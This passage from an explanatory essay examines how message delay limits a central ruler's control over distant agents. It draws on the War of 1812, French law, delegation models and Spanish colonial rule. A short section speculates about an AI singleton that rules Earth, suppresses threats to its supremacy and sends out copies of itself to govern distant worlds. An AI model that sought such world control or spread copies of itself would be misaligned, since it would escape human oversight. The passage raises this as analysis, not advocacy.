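# Communication delay and the control of distant subordinates by a central ruler

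## What is communication delay, and when is it too long?

Communication delay is the time a message takes to arrive. It matters to anyone who directs people from a distance, and most of all to a government whose territories lie weeks or months away. Such a government acts on old news, and the situation has changed again by the time anyone can carry out its orders. For most of history, a long-distance message travelled only as fast as a runner, a horse or a ship. The electric telegraph ended that on Earth in the nineteenth century. No known technology can send a message across space faster than light.

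The last weeks of the War of 1812, between Britain and the United States, show the effect. Negotiators signed a peace treaty at Ghent, in what is now Belgium, on 24 December 1814. Fifteen days later, a British army attacked Andrew Jackson's line outside New Orleans. In the main assault, the British lost 2,034 men killed, wounded, captured or missing, and the Americans lost 62, according to *The U.S. Army Campaigns of the War of 1812* (2026). Library of America's *The War of 1812* (2014) reports that the treaty did not reach New York until 11 February 1815.

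The Battle of New Orleans, in January 1815, was fought while Britain and the United States were still at war. Under the first article of the Treaty of Ghent, the fighting would stop once both governments had ratified, and the American ratification came in mid-February. Many accounts nevertheless place the battle after the war, and even the introduction to the National Archives' *Treaty of Ghent* dates the American victory "after the official peace". Slow mail alone did not cause the battle. The National Park Service's *The Treaty of Ghent* explains that the British wanted the fighting to go on until ratification because they feared the Americans would ask for changes. But even if London had wanted a ceasefire on Christmas Eve, the order could not have reached Louisiana before the battle two weeks later, because the Atlantic crossing took about six weeks.

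Fort Bowyer is a clearer case. After the defeat at New Orleans, the same British force landed near Mobile on 8 February and besieged this small American fort, whose garrison marched out as prisoners on 12 February. Thirteen British soldiers and one American died. About two days later, a British sloop brought word of the treaty, signed seven weeks earlier. It required each side to return any place it had taken, even after the signing, so Britain had to give back the fort.

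### The delay ratio

Message delay, in the sense used from here on, is the time a message takes to travel one way. From Ghent to the coast near Mobile it was a little over fifty days. The round trip is the time for a report to go out and an answer to come back, so on that route about a hundred days. Response time is how soon somebody must act on a situation before the chance passes or the harm follows. For the siege of Fort Bowyer it was five days at most. Dividing the round trip by the response time gives the delay ratio:

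delay ratio = round trip ÷ response time = 100 days ÷ 5 days = 20

When the ratio is well above 1, the centre cannot decide the matter itself. Somebody on the spot decides, or nobody does.

A hundred-day delay can be ruinous or harmless, depending on the task. In the table below, the two military examples come from the Gulf campaign, and the tax example is invented.

| Matter to decide | Response time | Delay ratio for a round trip of 100 days |
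|---|---|---|
| The assault of 8 January 1815 | 1.5 hours | about 1,600 |
| The siege of Fort Bowyer | 5 days | 20 |
| A new rate for a yearly tax, due at the next assessment | 365 days | about 0.3 |

Whether a communication delay is too long depends on how soon a response is needed. A minister across the ocean could set a tax rate without loss, because nobody needs the new rate before the assessment. The same minister could not help a besieged fort, even if one ship carried both letters, because his orders would arrive too late. How soon a response is needed is partly a matter of judgment, since it depends on which losses one counts. A tax decision can be as urgent as a siege if the cargo to be taxed sails next week.

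A ratio below 1 does not guarantee that the centre can decide in time, because the formula leaves out the time the centre spends deliberating. The round trip and the deliberation together must take less than the response time. One exchange of letters may also not be enough, and a second doubles the effective ratio. In *A Double-Edged Sword* (2010), the historian Daniel Headrick quotes an 1852 complaint from Lord Dalhousie, the governor-general of India. Dalhousie said that London would ask for further information, which started a fresh correspondence, and that several authorities in England would then consult one another, so even measures that everybody favoured progressed slowly.

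A ruler can also save a voyage by sending a conditional order in advance. The official who carried the treaty to America also brought the British ratification, with instructions to stop hostilities only if the United States ratified without changes. London therefore did not have to wait for the American answer before sending its reply. The treaty allowed four months for the exchange of ratifications, and the two sides completed it in eight weeks. A conditional order like this is a narrow form of delegation, which means letting somebody else decide without prior approval.

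In economics, a principal gives a task to an agent, who has their own goals and knowledge. The British government was a principal whose two agents off Louisiana disagreed. After 8 January, Admiral Cochrane and other naval officers wanted to try again to take New Orleans, but the army officers did not. The goal gap is the difference between what the agent wants and what the principal wants. Drift is a gradual change in the agent's goals or beliefs after the agent leaves the centre. Delay lets both affect the agent's actions for longer, because the principal learns late what the agent has done.

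### How long messages have taken

The table gives one-way and round-trip delays for some routes discussed later. The historical figures are for ordinary good passages, and a storm or a missed sailing could add months.

| Route and channel | One way | Round trip | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay riders over 2,700 km, the length of the Persian Royal Road | 9 to 14 days | 18 to 28 days | Length from Headrick; assumes 200 to 300 km a day, a fast relay |
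| Madrid to Mexico City, ship and road | roughly 3 to 4 months | over half a year | Order of magnitude |
| Madrid to Lima, ship and road | roughly 6 to 9 months | a year or more | Order of magnitude |
| Madrid to Manila, by way of Mexico | a year or more | two years or more | Order of magnitude |
| Britain to India by sail, before the 1830s | 4 to 6 months | 1 to 2 years, with waits in port | Headrick |
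| London to Bombay by telegraph, 1870 | 6 hours | 12 hours | Headrick |
| The same, by 1900 | 1 to 2 hours | 2 to 4 hours | Headrick |
| Optical fibre halfway round the Earth | 0.1 seconds | 0.2 seconds | 20,000 km at 200,000 km per second, the speed of light in glass |
| Earth to the Moon | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds | Distance ÷ speed of light |
| Earth to Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 6 to 44 minutes | Distance ÷ speed of light |
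| Earth to Neptune | about 4 hours | about 8 hours | Distance ÷ speed of light |
| Earth to Proxima Centauri, the nearest star after the Sun | about 4.2 years | more than 8 years | Distance ÷ speed of light |

The figures in the Spanish rows are the least certain, because sailings followed the seasons and a letter to Manila had to cross two oceans. *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy*, an essay in The Space Review on government beyond Earth, gives a delay of 4 to 24 minutes for Mars. The range in the table is based on the planet's nearest and farthest distances from Earth, about 55 and 400 million kilometres.

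A radio signal from Earth reaches Neptune sooner than a telegram from London reached Bombay in 1870. On delay alone, the whole solar system out to Neptune is within the range of what the Victorians regarded as fast communication. A signal's round trip to Proxima Centauri, however, would take several times as long as a message's round trip between Madrid and Manila took.

A channel's delay is separate from its bandwidth, the amount of information it carries per unit of time. Adding ships to a sea route, for example, raises its bandwidth but does not shorten the voyage. A mail ship to India was slow but could carry sacks of reports, accounts and maps. The first telegraph route to India, a land line through the Ottoman Empire that opened in 1865, delivered a message in a little over six days on average, but twenty words cost two pounds seventeen shillings and operators often garbled the text.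 An official in London could have a short answer by telegraph in a fortnight or a full one by mail in months.

### Laws that allowed for distance

Governments knew about these delays and allowed for them in law. Under the second article of the Treaty of Ghent, ships captured after a certain date had to be returned to their owners, and the date was later for more distant waters. The limit was twelve days after ratification off most of the North American coast, thirty days in the rest of the North Atlantic and the Gulf of Mexico, forty in the Baltic and the Mediterranean, and up to 120 in the remotest seas. On 23 March 1815, five weeks after ratification, the American brig *Hornet* captured the British *Penguin* off Tristan da Cunha, in the South Atlantic. The capture was well within the limit for those waters, so the treaty did not require her return.

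France did something similar for its whole body of legislation. The first article of the Civil Code of 1804, which Criminocorpus' *Le Code civil* (2023) reproduces from the original edition, made a law enforceable in each part of the country once people there could know of its promulgation, the formal act that puts a law into force. In the department where the government sat, the law counted as known one day after promulgation. Every other department had one further day for each ten myriametres, or 100 kilometres, between the city of promulgation and the department's chief town. A law therefore took effect nine days after promulgation in a department whose chief town was 800 kilometres from Paris, and for more than a week the law in force there differed from the law in Paris.

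An earlier French statute, of 1795, had used the actual delay. A law bound each department from the day the official bulletin reached the chief town, and local administrators recorded the arrival in a register. According to the Conseil d'État's *Publication et entrée en vigueur des lois et de certains actes administratifs* (2001), Napoleon Bonaparte, then First Consul, did not want the force of a law outside Paris to depend on an event that the central government did not fully control, or on a court's finding that the bulletin had arrived. The mail was no faster under the Code, but a late coach or a careless clerk could no longer change the date. A decree of 1870 returned to the date of arrival, this time of the official journal. The difference between Paris and the provinces lasted for more than a century after the telegraph came into use, until a 2004 reform, in AP-HP's *Ordonnance n° 2004-164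 du 20 février 2004* (2004), made laws take effect by default on the day after publication.

These devices suit matters with long response times. A judge can use a graded date to decide which ship to give back, or when a contract falls under a new rule, but it would not have helped at Fort Bowyer.

### Messages and force

A subordinate may refuse an order even if it arrives in time. The centre then has to send people, ships or machines that can compel obedience, and the time this takes is the enforcement delay. It should be measured separately from message delay, though for a long time the difference hardly mattered. Before the telegraph, a letter and a regiment bound for India travelled on the same kinds of ship and spent the same four to six months at sea, although the regiment also took time to assemble. The difference was larger on land, where relay riders easily outran marching infantry.

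The telegraph let messages travel far faster than people. By the end of the nineteenth century, a telegram usually went from London to Bombay in one or two hours. In 1913, by Headrick's figures, the voyage from England to Bombay still took twenty-one days, or thirteen for a traveller who took the train to southern Italy and boarded the steamer there. A soldier sent by sea therefore took about 250 to 500 times as long to arrive as an order. A spacecraft on a typical path to Mars takes about seven months, at least ten thousand times as long as a radio message.

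A ruler can shorten the enforcement delay by keeping troops near the places where trouble may come. The delay then depends on the distance to the nearest troops that will obey, wherever the capital is. But their commander is also an agent, who is just as far from the centre and may have different goals from the ruler's. The Space Review essay suggests another possibility, enforcing embargoes with expiring access keys instead of naval patrols. If a settlement's machines stop when the centre declines to renew a key, the centre can enforce an embargo by sending or withholding a message, without a fleet, as long as the people there cannot replace the system that checks the key.

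### Two questions about artificial intelligence

Both delays matter for a singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A world government could be a singleton, and so could an AI system that ruled the Earth. The agency's powers would include preventing any threat to its own supremacy, internal or external, and exercising effective control over the major features of its domain. Both powers depend on responding in time. The agency has to resist a threat before it grows too strong, and it can hardly control an event effectively if it responds only afterwards.

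Communication delay might still limit an AI that governed the whole Earth, as it limited earlier rulers, if the AI thought far faster than a human. Fibre carries a message to the far side of the planet in about a tenth of a second. Hardly any matter of government is that urgent, but a tenth of a second might be a long time for such a mind. The relevant measure would then be subjective delay, which is message delay measured by how much thinking a mind does while it waits.

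The other question is how far a subordinate that shares the ruler's goals can make up for messages that arrive too late. It arises across planets, stars and galaxies, where better engineering cannot bring the delay below the travel time of light and the ruler would have to rely on whoever, or whatever, is on the spot. The Space Review essay states, "No single capital can govern across light-speed delay in any ordinary sense." The essay is about human settlements with their own interests and habits. An AI might send out copies of itself or agents built to share its goals, subordinates of a kind the Spanish and British empires never had.

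## Why does delay limit what a ruler can control?

Delay weakens a distant ruler because corrections arrive after the fault has changed, the people on the spot know more than the ruler does, and punishment may come too late to outweigh the gains from misconduct. A small model of each effect shows how large it can be and what it depends on. Each model reduces a province to one or two numbers, so it can help identify what matters but cannot predict what a real governor would do. The garrisons and salaries in the examples are invented.

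### Corrections that arrive late

Suppose a ruler wants 1,000 soldiers in a frontier province and hears that the garrison is 400 short. He sends recruits at a rate proportional to the shortfall, and changes the rate whenever a new report comes in. Let x be the shortfall, t the time, and k the strength of the ruler's response. Let τ (the Greek letter tau) be the whole delay of the loop, which is the round trip plus the time for deliberating and for carrying out the order. Then

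dx/dt = −k · x(t − τ)

The left side is the rate at which the shortfall is changing now. The right side depends on the shortfall one full delay ago, because that is the latest figure the ruler could have used. If he kept sending recruits at the same rate, they would fill the reported gap in a time of 1/k, which is six months when k = 2 per year.

How the error then changes depends only on the product kτ. Haskovec (2020), in *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay*, gives the conditions for k = 1. If kτ is at most 1/e (about 0.37), the error shrinks steadily toward zero. If kτ is between 1/e and π/2 (about 1.57), the garrison swings above and below its target, but the swings die out. If kτ is above π/2, each swing is larger than the last.

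The table applies this to a one-year loop. It assumes the shortfall had stood at 400 for at least a year before the first recruits arrived.

| Time in which the ruler tries to fill the gap | kτ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 years | 0.37 | About 250 short after one year, 130 after two and 60 after three, with no overshoot |
| 1 year | 1 | On target after one year, 200 too many after two, about 95 short after a little over four, then smaller swings |
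| 6 months | 2 | 600 too many after a year and a half, about 830 short after 3.4 years, about 1,150 too many after 5.3 |

The faster a ruler tries to correct a shortage, the more he overshoots. When the garrison reaches its target of 1,000, he is still acting on reports of a shortage, so recruits keep arriving for another year. To avoid any overshoot, a ruler with a one-year loop must spread the correction over at least 2.7 years. A commander on the spot with a ten-day loop could fill the same gap in 27 days without overshooting.

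The garrison peaks one delay after it passes the target, so by symmetry a complete swing lasts about four delays. *Delayed control driven oscillations in plant roots* (Noronha, Kaneko and Fujimoto, 2026) derives this fourfold rule and compares it with the behaviour of thale cress, a small plant whose roots often grow in waves on a flat surface. A root that tilts away from the vertical takes about two hours to start correcting its course. The length of root in each wave agreed with the length estimated from the growth speed and four times the delay.

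In their model the response levels off when the error is large, so the swings settle at a fixed size instead of growing. Something similar would happen to a garrison, since no ruler has unlimited recruits. Irregular mail also changes the limits. If the ruler reacts to a mixture of reports, many recent and a few very old, Haskovec's condition for avoiding overshoot can tighten from a delay of 0.37 to an average delay of 0.25, although in that case the swings always die out.

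The ruler in the equation also reacts only to the latest report and forgets the recruits who are already at sea. A clerk with a ledger could subtract those recruits from his next order, which would remove much of the overshoot. But the clerk could not account for desertions and epidemics in the province since the last report, because news of them would not have reached the capital.

### Old news against a biased agent

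Now suppose the right size of the garrison changes as enemies gather and disperse. Each month brings a random change, independent of the others and as likely up as down, with variance (the average squared change) σ². The variances of independent changes add, so if the ruler's order rests on news that is T months old when the order takes effect, his expected squared error is σ²T.

A governor on the spot knows the right number today, but he wants b more soldiers than the ruler does. This is the goal gap, and it makes his squared error b² every time. The ruler does better by delegating when σ²T is larger than b², which means

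T > b² ÷ σ²

Suppose the right number of men changes by about 50 in a typical month, and the governor always wants 100 too many. The threshold is then 100² ÷ 50², or 4 months. If the report takes four months to arrive, the ruler deliberates for one, and the order takes another four, then T is 9 months and the ruler's typical error is 150 men. The governor's error is 100, so the ruler should leave the decision to him. In a province one month away, with no time spent deliberating, T is 2 months and the ruler's typical error is about 71 men, so he should decide for himself.

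The formula implies that a smaller goal gap can make up for slower messages in every later case of distant rule. A governor with a gap of 50 men serves the ruler as well as month-old news would, even if the voyage takes at least four months. Halving the gap helps as much as cutting the age of the news to a quarter, because the formula squares the gap. This holds for any agent, including an AI system with a small goal gap.

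The threshold also falls when conditions change faster. If the right number of men changes by 100 a month, the same governor should decide once the news is more than a month old. In a quiet province, where it changes by only 10 a month, the threshold is more than eight years.

The delay T can be much longer than the voyages. In communications engineering, *Sampling of the Wiener Process for Remote Estimation over a Channel* (2017) defines the age of information as the time since the sender took the newest reading that the receiver has. If the passage takes four months and one fleet arrives each year, the ruler's latest news is four months old when a fleet comes in and sixteen months old just before the next one.

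The timing of reports also matters. *Remote Estimation of the Wiener Process over a Channel with Random Delay* (Sun, Polyanskiy and Uysal-Biyikoglu, 2017) studies how to estimate a randomly wandering quantity from a distance, using delayed readings. If the sender schedules readings without regard to the quantity's value, the best schedule keeps the receiver's information as fresh as possible. The sender can make the error much smaller by waiting until the quantity has moved by a set amount. By the same reasoning, a governor who writes when something significant happens is more useful than one who writes every quarter. But the governor then decides which events to report, and he may want to hide some of them from the ruler.

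### How much freedom to give

The Chinese military writer Sun Tzu taught that a general in the field should not blindly obey his monarch. Zheng (2015), in *Military Moral Hazard and the Fate of Empires*, quotes the maxim and points out that it was older than the Chinese empire, whose rulers nevertheless kept their generals under close control. The maxim evidently did not settle how much freedom a general should have.

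Economists have studied this problem since Bengt Holmström's work on delegation, mostly without reference to distance. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) restates his 1984 model. The principal wants the decision to match the circumstances, which only the agent can see, and the agent always wants a decision higher than the principal's by a fixed amount b. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the actual decision and the one it wants. The principal cannot pay for good decisions but can choose which decisions to permit. When every circumstance in a range is equally likely, the best rule is to let the agent choose any decision up to a cap.

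In the garrison example, suppose the province may need any number of soldiers from 0 to 1,000 and the governor always wants 200 more than it needs. The best cap on the garrison is 800. When the province needs fewer than 600, the governor takes 200 too many. When it needs more than 600, he takes 800, which is the average need in those cases. The ruler's typical error is 171 men, compared with 200 if the governor is free to choose any number and 289 if the ruler fixes the garrison at 500. If the governor wants a larger excess, the cap should be lower, and once that excess reaches 500 the ruler does best to fix the number himself.

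A cap suits a distant ruler because he can set it years ahead, and the governor can apply it without a message from him. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) examines a setting closer to a real monarchy, where one principal outlasts many agents, and finds that a threshold on the agent's choices, such as a cap, is still the best arrangement when the principal's and agent's goals differ only slightly.

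More uncertainty generally calls for more delegation, but there are exceptions. Anesi and Seidmann change one assumption by allowing only a finite number of possible circumstances. The best set of permitted decisions then has gaps, which stop the agent from choosing a convenient compromise. In an example with three circumstances that are not equally likely, a riskier environment makes delegation less valuable. The threshold b² ÷ σ² is exact only for the random wandering and squared losses assumed in deriving it.

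Instead of delegating, a ruler could ask the governor for advice and decide for himself. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compares the two and finds that the principal should delegate to a better-informed agent as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. Delay adds to that uncertainty, so it strengthens the case for delegating. Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. But a superior who enjoys making decisions, the kind of person Dessein and Holden (2021) consider in *Organizations with Power-Hungry Agents*, may hold on to a decision even when he knows too little to make it well.

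A ruler can also lose control while keeping the right to make every decision. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. In their model, a superior who has learned the facts chooses the project he prefers, while one who does not know them approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, for fear of choosing something worse. Suppose that a ruler learns the facts in 10 per cent of cases and the governor, independently, learns them in 80 per cent. The ruler then makes the real choice in 10 per cent of cases and approves the governor's proposal in 72 per cent. In the other 18 per cent, neither knows enough to act.

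Urgency shifts real authority further towards the subordinate. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the superior can investigate a proposal only after it arrives, while the project's useful life is passing. The shorter that life, the sooner the superior stops checking and approves, and a superior who trusts the subordinate enough approves without checking at all. A round trip across an ocean can use up all of that time before any investigation starts.

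In this model, a subordinate who expects his superior to overrule him has less reason to find out the facts, so a distant ruler who cannot interfere may get more effort from his governor. The right to overrule can also reduce what the ruler hears, because a subordinate whose goals are far from his superior's gains by withholding information that would help the superior reject his plans.

Aghion and Tirole also describe a compromise, in which the agent starts without approval and the principal may stop the work later at some loss. The principal should then intervene only if letting the work continue would do more harm than stopping it. Distance increases the loss from stopping. A minister who hears within a week that a governor is building an unwanted fort can save most of the money. If he hears after six months and his order takes another six months to arrive, the fort may be finished.

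### Punishment that comes too late

A ruler who must delegate can still threaten to punish. Suppose an agent earns a salary of w a year and could take another g a year by cheating. T is now the number of years before the ruler finds out and the agent's dismissal takes effect, after which the agent earns nothing. The agent discounts future money at a rate of r a year.

An honest agent who expects to keep the post indefinitely has an income worth w ÷ r today. A dishonest one has an income worth (w + g) × (1 − e^(−rT)) ÷ r. Honesty pays at least as well as cheating if

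T ≤ ln(1 + w/g) ÷ r

where ln is the natural logarithm. With a discount rate of 10 per cent, the limits are as follows.

| What the agent can take each year | Longest delay at which dismissal still deters |
|---|---|
| One tenth of the salary | 24 years |
| As much as the salary | 6.9 years |
| Ten times the salary | 11 months |
| A hundred times the salary | 36 days |

A ruler who needs two years to detect and dismiss a thief can stop petty theft by threatening dismissal, but that threat will not stop a governor who can take ten times his salary. The ruler could raise the salary, which would have to be at least 22 per cent of what the governor could steal each year if the delay is two years, or 10.5 per cent if it is one year. Delay therefore accounts for part of what a distant government pays its officials.

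A dangerous posting weakens the threat of dismissal. If one official in ten dies each year, the effective discount rate rises from 10 to about 20 per cent, and every limit in the table falls by half. Short terms of office weaken the threat even more, because an official who must leave soon has little to lose. With a two-year delay and an indefinite post, dismissal deters an official who could steal up to 4.5 times his salary. If the post lasts three years, the limit falls to 0.43 times his salary.

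A ruler can make up for a late penalty by making it heavier. For the governor who can steal ten times his salary, with a two-year delay and an indefinite post, the ruler would have to add a fine of about twelve years' pay to dismissal. The governor would have stolen about twenty years' pay by then, enough to cover the fine if the ruler could find the money. The Spanish crown and the trading companies asked officials for security in advance, which avoided the need to find the money later. If the agent refuses to leave or to pay, the time needed to enforce the penalty also adds to T.

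The formula assumes that the ruler will carry out the threat. *Governing Local Bureaucracy in a Centralized State* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its model, a ruler can punish a local official by taking over his work, but then loses the official's local knowledge, so the punishment hurts both of them. The official will believe the threat only if the ruler can expect to gain from restoring good delegated government afterwards. Liu and colleagues conclude that in the long run no such state can simultaneously have hard-working officials, full use of local knowledge and freedom from abuse.

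Revolt is the greatest temptation for a distant general, which may explain why Chinese emperors kept their generals under such close control. Zheng argues that slow information made it useful to give a frontier army wide freedom, but that the same freedom helped the army seize the throne. In Zheng's model, an army stays loyal only if its share of the empire's wealth is at least equal to its chance of winning a revolt, so an army with a 30 per cent chance must receive at least 30 per cent of the wealth. Giving an army more power improves its chances against both foreign enemies and its own government, so the ruler must also give it a larger share to keep it loyal.

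Zheng attributes the difference between the two empires to their neighbours. Rome fought wealthy enemies and could pay part of the army's share from plunder, whereas China's enemies were poorer and it had to take the money from its own taxpayers. By Zheng's count, 61.7 per cent of Roman emperors up to 476 owed the throne to the military, compared with 20 per cent of Chinese emperors between 221 BC and 1912. Two empires are too few to establish the cause, but messages were slow in both, so delay alone cannot have determined how much freedom each gave its generals.

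### What the models leave out

The delegation threshold assumes that the agent sees local conditions perfectly. A new governor doesn't, and may know less than an experienced minister at home. If the governor's own misjudgments have a variance of v, delegation is better only when σ²T is larger than b² + v. In the garrison example, a newcomer who misjudges the right number by about 140 men raises the threshold from 4 months to 12. When his error falls to about 50 men, the threshold falls to 5 months. But his goals can drift while he learns about the province. If the gap between his goals and the ruler's has meanwhile grown from 100 men to 150, the threshold rises again to 10 months.

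The models also leave out conditional instructions, such as those that travelled to America with the Treaty of Ghent. Such an instruction moves the feedback loop to the province. If the governor has a standing order to recruit whenever the garrison falls below 900, recruiting starts within days, and the ruler needs to write only when he wants to change that number.

A ruler who could foresee every contingency would have little need to delegate. Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein, in *Contract Complexity, Incentives, and the Value of Delegation*, start from the standard result that centralised decisions then do at least as well as delegated ones. They study contracts that can cover only a limited number of contingencies, a limit that makes delegation valuable. A ruler soon reaches that limit, because ten circumstances that may each be present or absent make 1,024 combinations, too many to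 write separate orders for. Someone on the spot must also judge whether an order's condition has been met, and a biased agent can judge in his own favour.

Delegation is hardest when agents must act together. Each governor has fresh news of his own province, but his news of the other provinces may be as old as the ruler's. Suppose two governors need garrisons of the same size for a joint campaign, but the size that suits each province drifts independently. A single order from the capital will be out of date in both provinces, but the garrisons will match. If each governor instead sets his garrison to suit local conditions, the garrisons will differ more and more over time.

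Let m be the weight the ruler puts on the squared difference between the two garrisons, relative to the weight on the squared error in either one. If both governors have the same goal gap, the delegation threshold becomes b² ÷ (σ² × (1 − m)). With m at one half, the threshold in the garrison example doubles from 4 months to 8. If m is 1 or more, delegation never does better than central orders, however old the ruler's news is, because delay worsens independent decisions at least as fast as it worsens central orders. This fits Aghion and Tirole's observation that firms have traditionally kept decisions that affect the whole company, such as bargaining with unions, at headquarters, while leaving manufacturing and purchasing to the divisions.

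## How did the Spanish crown govern officials months away?

For about three centuries, the Spanish crown governed territories in the Americas and the Philippines through officials who rarely had time to ask for instructions and wait for a reply. The historian John Leddy Phelan (2018), in *Autoridad y flexibilidad en la burocracia imperial española*, a translation of a 1960 article, writes that an exchange of letters between Spain and a colonial official took one to two years. Despite this delay, the crown could choose which officials to send and collect reports on them from people who disliked them.

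The king and the Council of the Indies headed the government of the overseas territories. The council, a body of ministers in Spain, was responsible for the territories' laws, finances, courts, defence, church and trade. Before the eighteenth century, two viceroys represented the king in the Americas, one in Mexico City for New Spain and one in Lima for Peru. Governors had much the same powers in more remote districts such as the Philippines. Each viceroy or governor worked alongside an audiencia, a high court that also advised him and took over the government if a viceroy died suddenly. In the provinces, local magistrates called corregidores or alcaldes mayores collected tribute and judged cases.

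A viceroy was fairly free to decide routine business but had to refer questions of policy to Spain. He had only weak control over his colleagues, because the crown appointed the judges and treasury officials, and they wrote directly to the Council.

### An order to Manila

In 1767 Charles III ordered the expulsion of the Jesuits, a Catholic order of missionaries and teachers, from all his dominions. His decree, *Expulsion of the Jesuits*, refers to a council meeting of 29 January. Jackson's *The Expulsion of the Jesuits from Puebla in 1767* (2024) dates the first steps in New Spain to 25 June. The later dates in the table come from Lorenzo García's *Las dimisorias del P. Juan Francisco Romero*.

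| Date | Event | Time since the council met |
|---|---|---|
| 25 June 1767 | Officials in New Spain begin the expulsion | 5 months |
| 17 May 1768 | The government in Manila learns of the order | 15½ months |
| 1 August 1768 | A ship leaves with 64 Jesuits | 18 months |
| 22 October 1768 | A storm has forced the ship back to port near Manila | 21 months |
| 24 November 1768 | The governor writes to Madrid about the failed voyage | 22 months |
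| 23 January 1770 | Another ship leaves, with 68 Jesuits | 36 months |

If the governor's report took as long to travel as the order had, it reached Madrid in about March 1770, after the second ship had sailed. Any reply would have arrived in the middle of 1771. The officials in Manila therefore had to settle the problems the storm had caused themselves. How strictly they applied the king's order to the Jesuits depended on which judge was in charge. Manuel Galbán confined the Jesuit leaders in the houses of other religious orders. They returned to their own college as his health failed, and his successor, Domingo Blas de Basaraz, was much friendlier to them.

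In October 1769 the Jesuits' superior in Manila dismissed a priest, Juan Francisco Romero, from the order. Madrid's instructions did not cover priests dismissed while waiting for the ship. Basaraz handled this gap carefully, leaving Romero's future for the king to decide in Europe. He reasoned that Romero had been a Jesuit when the decree reached him and so should travel with the rest.

Spanish law allowed officials to argue, against most orders, that the king had misunderstood the facts. Charles III kept his reasons for the order "in my royal mind", so an official who disliked it would have found that argument hard to make, since the king had not stated any facts.

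### "I obey but do not carry out"

An official who thought an order unjust or harmful could suspend it with the formula *obedezco pero no cumplo*, "I obey but do not carry out". Bermejo Cabrero (2021), in *La idea medieval de contrafuero en León y Castilla*, traces the idea to medieval Castile, where each town had its own privileges and the royal chancery often issued letters that violated them. Sometimes the chancery sent out contradictory letters on the same question, each threatening penalties for officials who did not comply.

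The towns raised the problem in the Cortes, the assembly in which their representatives met the king. At Burgos in 1379 the king agreed that officials should obey letters obtained against the law but not carry them out until someone had consulted him. At Briviesca in 1387 he went further and declared that such letters would have no effect, even if they expressly overrode the law they broke or the Briviesca rule itself.

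An older law code, the thirteenth-century *Partidas*, gave the king more authority. If one of his letters damaged a town's common rights, officials were to ask him to withdraw it, but if he insisted they had to comply. Castilian practice also distinguished between reversible and irreversible acts. Under rules of 1293, officials were not to carry out a death sentence based on a disputed letter, but they could seize property provisionally while they waited for an answer.

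According to Phelan, an official overseas who used the formula accepted the king's authority by saying "I obey", on the old Roman principle that a ruler who knew all the facts would not will an injustice. By adding "I do not carry out", he took personal responsibility for postponing the order. He had to justify himself to the Council at once, and the Council then repeated or changed the order. He could suspend that order too, in the hope that the matter would be forgotten. Each exchange took one to two years, so two suspensions gave him a delay of two to four years. If he misjudged the Council's patience, he risked a reprimand, demotion, dismissal or prison.

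The formula in effect let the person with more recent news temporarily veto an order. The delay does little harm when the status quo can safely continue for a while, but it prolongs the damage when the order was meant to stop a continuing harm.

The New Laws of 1542 provide an early example of both the benefits and the harms of letting distant officials suspend royal orders. The laws would have phased out the encomienda, a grant that let a settler take tribute and labour from an Indigenous community. Francisco Tello de Sandoval, whom the crown sent to enforce them in New Spain, published the laws, suspended the most radical chapters and reported to the Council. Charles V revoked the chapter on encomiendas in 1545. In Peru, the viceroy Blasco Núñez Vela insisted on enforcement, and rebel colonists killed him in 1546. Peru had only just come out of a civil war among the conquerors, so the two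 cases are not fully comparable, but Tello's delay probably spared New Spain a similar revolt. It also left Indigenous people under the encomienda.

Phelan's main example comes from the next century. An epidemic between 1576 and 1579 killed a large part of the Indigenous population of New Spain and left the colony short of labour. Decrees of 24 November 1601 and 26 May 1609 called for a drastic cut in the work demanded of the survivors. The viceroys and the audiencia accepted the reasons for the decrees but expected them to cause famine in the cities, so they formally acknowledged the decrees without carrying them out.

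### Flexibility or evasion?

Phelan concluded that the wide gap between law and practice was a necessary part of the Spanish imperial system. He argued that it gave subordinates a voice while the centre kept control, and that new instructions from Spain usually reflected the views of officials overseas to some extent. He borrowed a model from Andrew Gunder Frank's work on Soviet industry, in which superiors issue more demands than anyone can meet, and some of the demands conflict. The subordinate picks the ones that fit local circumstances and that he expects his superiors to care about. They can still punish him for neglecting any of the others, so he keeps trying to guess what they really want. In colonial Mexico, for example, the crown wanted officials to protect Indigenous workers but also to maintain an economy that relied on their labour.

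In *We, the King*, the historian Adrian Masters argues that virtually all royal decrees began as petitions from subjects, and that ministers often copied the petitioners' wording. If so, a viceroy who suspended a decree was often blocking a request from somebody else in the colonies, perhaps from one of his opponents. This complicates Phelan's view of the formula "we obey, but do not comply". It is also why Masters rejects the common opposing view, that the crown tried to regulate everything and its subjects escaped by dragging their feet and reciting the formula.

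The labour decrees don't show whether viceroys suspended orders because they understood local conditions or because they wanted to please the settlers. The viceroys knew more than Madrid about the grain supply, which is a reason to let officials decide when news is old, but they also governed among settlers who wanted the workers. An honest official and one serving the settlers would have suspended the same decrees and given the same reasons. Cases where officials suspended orders that would have benefited them or their friends would be better evidence for Phelan, but he offers none. He presented his essay as a working hypothesis with little new data.

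### Philip II's paperwork

The conflicting orders came partly from the way the central government worked. By the death of Philip II in 1598, according to Masters, the Council had issued well over 110,000 pages of decrees, which clerks copied by hand into 300 to 500 huge volumes. That is about four pages a day since the Council's founding in 1524. Most of the decrees concerned small privileges. Geoffrey Parker, in *The Grand Strategy of Philip II* (1998), writes that Philip insisted on deciding even minor matters himself, on paper, and fell behind, which added to the delay.

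A government that answers petitions one at a time will contradict itself, because petitioners want different things and nobody can remember 110,000 pages. Its decisions also depend on who manages to get a case to court. In the 1580s ministers considered whether mestizos, people of mixed Indigenous and Spanish descent, could become priests in Peru. Masters finds that the Council had no clear preference. The petitioner Pedro Rengifo won, perhaps because his dossier was impressive.

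When the Council did try to be consistent, it could overlook differences between colonies. Phelan notes that it often sent the same decree to every audiencia in the empire and sometimes treated the Philippines as another Mexico.

### Rivals, complaints and inspections

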